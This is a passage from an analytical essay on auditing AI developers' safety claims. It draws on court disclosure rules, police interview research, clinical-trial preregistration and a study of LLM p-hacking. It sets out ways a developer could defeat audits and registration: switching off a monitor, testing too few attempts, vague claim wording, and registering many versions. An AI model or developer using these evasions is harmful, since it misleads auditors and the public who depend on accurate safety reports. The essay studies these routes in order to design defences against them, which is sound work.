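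Rachael Mulheron, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, monitored the pilot, relying largely on feedback from practitioners. Many lawyers complained that agreeing the list took too long and added to their clients' costs early in the case. Judges had to warn parties that the list was not meant to become another source of dispute. The scheme's designers later simplified it for less complex claims, generally those worth under £500,000, for which the list should have no more than five issues.

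The complaints are good evidence that agreeing a list of issues costs money, but weaker evidence on whether it saves more than it costs. Lawyers notice the expense of drafting the list immediately, whereas any saving comes months later, from documents that nobody has to read and nobody can count. The pilot was compulsory for most cases in these courts, so there was no randomly chosen group under the old rules for comparison. Commercial litigants also tend to have lawyers, money and their own copies of much of the correspondence, so they can identify issues more easily than most criminal defendants can.

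### Having to state facts before seeing the evidence

American federal courts went further and made some claimants justify their case before they could demand any documents. Discovery, the American term for disclosure in civil cases, is usually broad and expensive. For fifty years a claimant could get it with a fairly general complaint, if some set of facts might have supported the claim.

The Supreme Court changed this in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers of the regional telephone companies alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete, pointing out that each had stayed out of the others' territory. The Court held that this was not enough, because each company might have made the same choice independently. A complaint now had to contain facts that made an agreement plausible. The justices worried that defendants would otherwise settle weak cases to avoid the cost of discovery.

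In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court confirmed that the standard applied to all federal civil cases. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that senior officials had approved harsh treatment of detainees because of their religion, race or national origin. The Court found his allegations about the officials' motives too bare for his claim against them to proceed.

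Researchers disagree about how much the two rulings changed. Joe Cecil and colleagues at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, compared cases in 23 district courts from before *Twombly* and after *Iqbal*. The share of new cases in which defendants asked for dismissal rose from 4.0% to 6.2%. After allowing for differences between courts and types of case, the researchers found no general increase in the likelihood that a judge would grant the request, except in disputes over mortgages and similar loans.

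The law professor Jonah Gelbach objected that a stable success rate can hide a large effect. Suppose defendants used to challenge the 40 weakest of every 100 complaints, and judges dismissed 20. Under the stricter standard they challenge 60, and judges dismiss 30. The success rate is 50% both times, but judges have dismissed ten more complaints. Allowing for such changes in behaviour, Gelbach estimated that the new standard had harmed claimants in at least 15% to 21% of the cases in which defendants sought dismissal. William Hubbard tried to avoid the problem by examining cases that claimants had filed before *Twombly*, when nobody could have adapted to the new standard. He found no significant change in dismissals.

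All three studies concern whether cases survived. They do not establish whether claimants whose cases survived asked for fewer documents or more relevant ones, which is the effect that supporters of registered claims want. Dismissals reduce requests only by preventing some claimants from making any.

The rulings are hardest on claimants whose evidence is held by the other side. If the telephone companies did make an agreement, the proof was probably in their emails and their executives' memories. If officials did have an improper motive, the most likely place to find evidence of it was their internal memos. These claimants have to state the facts before they can obtain the documents they need to learn them. A claimant who was present at a car accident doesn't have this problem, because they can describe what they saw.

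If a rule required an auditor to show both that a request relates to a registered claim and that there is some reason to think the claim false, the auditor might need the requested material to justify the request. In the monitoring example, the company switched its monitor off for two nights in March. An auditor could easily request the monitor's operating log because it bears on a claim about monitoring, but could not offer any facts suggesting that the monitor had been turned off, because those facts are in the log. A rule for audit requests should therefore require the auditor to show what the material relates to, but not how likely it is to be damaging.

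### What this implies for audits

The court records suggest that a developer's registered claims would help less than supporters hope. Claims may help the developer's own staff to search, as the defence statement seems to have helped the police. But the records contain no good evidence that claims reduce the total amount of material handed over, and some evidence that negotiating over issues creates extra work.

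They also suggest that an audit needs a reliable index of the developer's records before it needs a rule on requests. A developer could generate much of this index automatically from the systems that already record its test runs, incident reports and safeguard changes. An auditor who can see from the index that test run 212 covered slow violations and has no published result can make a narrow request without help from the developer's claims. If the index omits that run, even the best-drafted claim is unlikely to lead the auditor to it.

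The English commercial courts offer a sensible model for the claims themselves. The developer and auditor could agree a short list of issues, which the auditor could add to, with a referee to settle disagreements. The developer would hand over any adverse results it already knew about on those issues. That duty would have to extend beyond the listed issues, or it might not cover the two nights in March.

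### A trial of two ways of asking

An experiment could test much of this directly. Its organisers would create an archive for an imaginary AI company, with perhaps 20,000 test records, messages and logs, and plant six faults in it. Three would contradict the company's registered claims, such as a bad test result the company had left out of its 95% figure. The other three, such as the two nights in March, would involve matters the claims did not cover.

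The organisers would then randomly assign teams of auditors to one of two rules. Claim-led teams would have to tie every request to a registered claim, while open-ended teams could ask for anything. Both would have the same number of hours. Another group would play the company's staff and answer the requests. A third set of teams could work under the compromise that lets auditors raise a new issue if they have good cause.

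| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Files requested, and hours the company spends finding and redacting them | Whether the rule reduces the burden on the developer |
| Share of the files received that auditors use in their findings | Whether requests become more relevant or merely smaller |
| Planted faults found, counted separately inside and outside the claims | What auditors miss because of the rule |
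| Share of the files matching a request that the company actually hands over | Whether a failure lies in the request or in the search |
| Disputes over requests, and hours spent on them | Whether arguing about relevance uses up the savings |
| False alarms | Whether open-ended teams report faults that do not exist |

The Liam Allan case is the reason for measuring what the company hands over. Without that measure, the organisers might blame a claim-led team for missing a fault when the team had asked about it in exactly the right terms and the company had not handed over the files. The organisers would know which files each request should have produced because they built the archive, whereas Crown Court inspectors seldom know this.

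The people playing the company should write the claims after they learn which rule applies, and should gain something if the auditors find no faults. Otherwise they would have no reason to write narrow claims, and the experiment would make the claim-led rule look safer than it is. Comparing the claims written under each rule would also show how much developers narrow their claims when the wording limits the auditor.

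If open-ended teams found the two missing nights 60% of the time and claim-led teams 30%, such a trial would need about 42 teams under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true figures were 60% and 50%, it would need almost 390 under each rule. At $300,000 each, the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate, 84 real audits would cost about $25 million, so the teams would have to work on exercises lasting a day or two instead. AI agents could play the auditors in hundreds of further runs at much lower cost, though they might not ask for the same things as people do.

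The result would still depend on which faults the organisers planted, since the claim-led rule would do well only if most of them lay inside the claims. The organisers should therefore report results separately for faults inside and outside the claims. Nobody knows what share of real faults falls inside developers' claims, and an experiment on an invented company cannot show this. Open-ended audits of real companies could begin to show it if auditors recorded whether each fault they found fell inside or outside the developer's published claims.

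## Does a statement in advance stop a party from changing its account?

An accused who changes his defence after giving a defence statement risks an adverse inference. Supporters of registered safety claims hope that registration will likewise deter developers from quietly adjusting their claims to fit the results. There is more direct evidence on whether advance statements deter such changes than on whether they narrow requests. Psychologists have run experiments on police interviews, and other researchers have compared preregistered scientific studies with unregistered ones.

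### Suspects who speak before they see the evidence

Suppose money disappears from a desk drawer and the police find a suspect's fingerprints on it. If an officer mentions the fingerprints at the start of the interview, a thief can say he was looking for a pen. If the officer first asks him to describe his day, he may deny going near the desk, and the fingerprints will contradict him. An innocent man who was looking for a pen has less reason to hide that he went to the desk.

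In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig (2005) tested this approach with 82 police trainees. Each interviewed a volunteer playing a suspect, who either lied or told the truth. Trainees who had learned to use the evidence strategically were right about whether the suspect was lying 85.4% of the time. The others were right 56.1% of the time, little better than guessing. Liars also contradicted the evidence more when questioned by a trainee who had learned this strategy.

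Timing may not explain the whole gap, because the training could have improved other parts of the interview too. In another experiment, Hartwig compared late and early disclosure directly. Observers judged 61.7% of suspects correctly when they watched interviews with late disclosure, compared with 42.9% for early disclosure.

*Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (Polman, Luther and colleagues) reports that guilty suspects contradict both the evidence and themselves more often when disclosure comes late. Late disclosure does not always help interviewers recognise them, however. In one experiment, five police officers interviewed 150 mock suspects, disclosing the evidence early, late or step by step. The officers did no better with late disclosure than with early disclosure, but with step-by-step disclosure they correctly identified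 67% of liars and 74% of truth-tellers. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz, 2021) therefore compares step-by-step disclosure with both older methods.

All these experiments depend on the suspect not knowing what evidence the interviewer has. *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that a guilty suspect who learns of the evidence at the outset can construct a story consistent with it. A developer already knows its own test results when it writes a safety claim, so it too can word the claim to avoid contradicting anything in its files.

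An auditor could recreate the suspect's uncertainty only with evidence the developer has not seen, such as a fresh set of planted violations or records from a customer who runs the same monitor. Even then, a contradiction would be a reason to ask questions, not proof of dishonesty. Innocent suspects sometimes contradict the evidence because they misremember, and Anthropic's first count of its security incidents was wrong because its search missed some transcripts.

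### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have a different reason to commit in advance. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If the researchers choose the main measure after seeing the data, they can pick whichever one improved. Registration is meant to prevent this by making them publicly record their primary outcome, the measure that determines whether the trial succeeds.

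*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register, before publication.

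Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary measure after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether those 12 include the trials that succeeded on their primary measure. That is close to the rate in the earlier trials.

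Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. The later trials were not noticeably more likely to compare a drug with another active treatment, which would have made a benefit harder to find. Industry involvement was common in the later trials and should have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute was more closely involved in designing trials. Journals had also begun to demand fuller reporting. Every trial after the dividing line had registered and none before it had, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the fall.

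The dates weaken the case further. According to the listed start years, 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the register. Researchers could not have registered those trials there before starting them, though they could have done so before seeing the results.

Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 such trials, found that 33, just over a quarter, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably had some effect in the heart trials, but the difference between 57% and 8% is too large to attribute to registration alone.

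### Papers accepted before anyone knows the results

Some journals go further and review a study's plan before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the paper, called a registered report, whatever the result. In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports with ordinary psychology papers and found that 44% of the registered reports supported their first hypothesis, against 96% of the ordinary papers.

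This format reduces two sources of bias by limiting researchers' freedom to change the analysis and preventing journals from rejecting a paper because its result is dull. The gap could therefore come largely from disappointing studies that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt. *Registered Reports*, the introduction to an early collection of replications, describes how the editors chose 14 proposals from 36 initial outlines. People often try to repeat an earlier finding because they suspect it was wrong.

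Another comparison left out registered reports, to isolate the effect of pre-registration without a promise of publication. It matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. On average, 69% of the results in the pre-registered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the unregistered ones. This kind of pre-registration seemed to make no difference to how often researchers reported positive results.

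That comparison has weaknesses too. It counted many results from each unregistered paper, including some the researchers may not have meant as hypothesis tests, whereas Scheel and colleagues looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper. Researchers who register may also differ from those who don't. O'Mahony observed in a 2023 thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, that there had been relatively little evidence on whether registered reports reduce bias as intended.

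The contrast suggests that a dated claim about an AI system may do little if the developer can still decide which results to publish. The nearest equivalent of a registered report would be for an auditor to agree before the test to publish the result, whatever it was.

### Outcomes that changed anyway

Medical researchers have often reported something other than what they registered. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the plan made before the trial began, using the full protocol where it was public and the registry entry otherwise.

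Of 67 trials, 58 had undisclosed discrepancies between their planned and reported outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial.

A discrepancy does not prove that somebody chased a better result. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge the researchers' motives or whether the changes affected a trial's conclusions. Some registry entries were vague, and one trial had three different sets of planned outcomes in three places. An earlier review they cite gives a better indication of bias. It covered eight studies of the effect of switching outcomes, and in half of the trials the switch favoured statistically significant results.

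The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* published 16 of its 20, after an average delay of 150 days.

Some editors defended the changes. Those at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be unsuitable and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". A researcher who discovers a better measure halfway through a study should be able to use it, and the reporting guidelines that Goldacre and colleagues applied allow this if the paper says what changed and why. Goldacre and colleagues themselves added two measures at the end of their own study and disclosed the change.

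The *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours for each trial. A public register makes it possible to catch a changed account, but somebody has to compare the documents, and someone with authority over the report has to act on any discrepancy.

### Registering a study for the next model

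Ordinary registration is weaker in AI research than in drug trials. Researchers register a drug trial before the patients have taken the drug, but anyone can run a released language model in minutes, find a prompt that gives the desired result and then register that prompt as the plan. Researchers call this kind of searching p-hacking, after the p-value that many statistical tests produce.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that a researcher register the whole procedure, with rules for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

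They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or an AI. Public chatbots did not yet exist, so they took the correct share of AI reviews to be zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change what the people keeping the diaries ate, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

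Thomas and colleagues gave both tasks to 20 models from four companies, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They counted a result as a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False findings on one model | 23 | 44 |
| Those that disappeared on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
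| Those that survived | 6 (26.1%) | 12 (27.3%) |

They then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model to appear was xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven setups that had produced false findings on the previous model did not do so on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the larger comparison, but it involves only one change of model.

The method still removed at least 60% of the false findings when Thomas and colleagues imitated a more cunning researcher, who chose the setup with the most extreme result or the one that had worked most often in the past. They also created real differences in the food data, and a repeat on the next model detected these about as well as a repeat on the same model.

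In the detailed results for the food task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and setup (24%) gave a false finding. A setup chosen because it had given a false finding on the previous model did so again 27% of the time, so choosing it gave the researcher almost no advantage. On the peer reviews, the rates were 12% for all usable combinations and 26% for setups chosen this way, so the choice still gave some advantage.

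Registering a weak test in advance prevents a researcher from exploiting its weakness but does not make the test stronger. The food task was still unreliable because its 53% threshold was so low. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time.

The method would also protect less well against a developer than against an outside researcher. Grok 4.20 came out six days after the registration, so the university researchers could not run it on 25 March, but xAI very probably could. A developer can test its own model privately for weeks before release, so registering a safety claim before the release date would not show that the developer made it before seeing results. The company with the monitor would have to register its claim before it had a working version of the next model, or an auditor would have to supply a test the company had never seen.

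### An empty field in the public record

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records of AI test results into a database covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The database has a field for a link to a pre-registration, which was filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks.

The zero means that a reader of these records would find no link to an earlier plan to compare with a result. Some people do register AI evaluations, however, as the study by Thomas and colleagues shows. Reuel and colleagues gathered most of their information from existing sources, and deliberately left decisions made before a test to separate registration systems. Another field, where developers can choose to state whether a benchmark is still maintained, was also empty.

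The database's other gaps would make such a comparison difficult anyway. About 96.5% of the reported results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers 0.0%.

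The organisation behind the database treats an empty field as a claim nobody has made, not as an error. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* adds that silence about a safety benchmark "is itself information". That is reasonable as long as readers remember that there may be many innocent reasons for leaving a new, optional field blank.

### When the developer hopes to find nothing

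Most research on registration concerns people who want a positive result, such as a drug company hoping to find a benefit or a psychologist hoping to find an effect. With many safety claims the incentive is reversed, because the developer hopes to report that a model cannot do something dangerous. A fall in positive results, which looked like progress in the heart trials, would therefore not be evidence of honesty in such claims.

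A developer can get a reassuring result just by testing too little. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of computer system. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails every time in a test of n attempts is:

0.98^n

If each attack independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes is about 36% in 50 attempts and about 2% in 200. A developer could register the 50-attempt test, follow the plan exactly and truthfully report no successful attacks. Half-hearted prompting would have a similar effect, because the model would fail at tasks that a determined attacker could get it to complete.

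A registration for this kind of claim therefore needs to state a minimum number of attempts and describe how hard the testers will try. There is some evidence that registration encourages larger tests. In the comparison of 193 pairs of psychology studies, the typical registered study had 216 participants and the typical unregistered one had 116. The registered studies were also more than twice as likely to include a calculation of the sample size they needed. These differences may exist only because careful researchers are more likely to register, but a registry could require that calculation from everybody.

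### Ways of defeating a registration

A developer could still fit its account to the evidence even if registration were compulsory. Each of the main ways of doing this has a plausible countermeasure, but there is little evidence that most of these countermeasures work.

| Method | Countermeasure | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Running the test privately before registering | A new test after registration, on material the developer has not seen | One experiment, on research findings and not on safety claims |
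| Vague wording | An independent reader checks the claim before the registry accepts it | Indirect, from registered reports |
| Registering many versions | A public numbered list, with a result for every entry | No direct test in AI |
| Departing from the plan without saying so | Somebody compares the plan and the report before publication | Little, and corrections after publication often failed |

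Private testing can be honest, because a company needs to try out its monitor before it can make a sensible claim about it. But the company could present a lucky trial run as the registered test, and a timestamp would not show this. A monitor that passed by luck will probably do worse on violations that an auditor plants after registration. Those violations must differ enough from the ones in the company's earlier tests, or the company could pass by training the monitor to recognise them.

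Vague wording lets a developer change its account without changing the text. If it registers a claim that its monitor "promptly flags serious violations", it can decide afterwards what counts as prompt and what counts as serious. Thomas and colleagues recommend rules precise enough for a third party to decide whether a new model qualifies. A registry could apply the same standard to safety claims by asking two independent readers to score the same sample records using the claim's wording. If they disagreed about which violations the monitor had flagged in time, the developer would have to rewrite the claim. Reviewers of registered reports already check plans in advance, but comparing those reports with ordinary papers cannot separate the effect of that check from the effect of the promise to publish.

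Registering several claims separately could defeat even the method of waiting for the next model. In the test on Grok 4.20, one of the seven false findings survived. A researcher who had registered all seven separately could have published only that one, and it would have looked like a properly registered success. A numbered public list would expose the other six, unless the researcher had registered them under other names. A company could do the same through subsidiaries or contractors, so the registry would have to forbid it.

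Unreported departures from a plan are the best documented problem, because of the medical trials. The correction letters came after publication, when editors had little to gain from admitting a mistake. An auditor could compare the plan with the results earlier and refuse to confirm the claim until the developer had explained every difference. Little research has examined whether such checks work, even in medicine. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, a study of how review before publication affects trial reports, identifies no other studies of that specific question.

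For an AI test, software could do part of the comparison in seconds. PREP-Eval already asks evaluators to explain each departure from their plan, and a program could check that the reported test used the registered prompts, settings and number of attempts. This would work only if the developer recorded those details, and the developers' own reports in the Evaluation Cards comparison contained none of the basic settings.
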